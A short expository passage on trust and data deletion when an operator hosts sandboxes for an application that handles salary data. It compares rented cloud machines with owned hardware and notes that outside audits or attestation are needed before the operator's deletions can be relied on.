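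The operator's assurance depends on what it owns. On rented virtual machines, it controls the sandboxes and their host software, but a cloud company controls the physical memory and disks. Renting a whole physical server excludes other tenants during the rental, but the operator still has to trust the company to erase the drives afterwards. The operator can complete NIST's certificate, including the serial number, and destroy the drive if necessary only if it owns the hardware.

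Self-hosting also covers only the sandbox. If the application sends questions and printed rows to an outside company's model, that company still receives the salary data. The manager also has to trust the operator instead of the provider, since she can't inspect the operator's server any more than the operator could inspect the provider's. An operator that wants her to rely on its deletions will therefore need an outside audit, an attestation she can check, or both.
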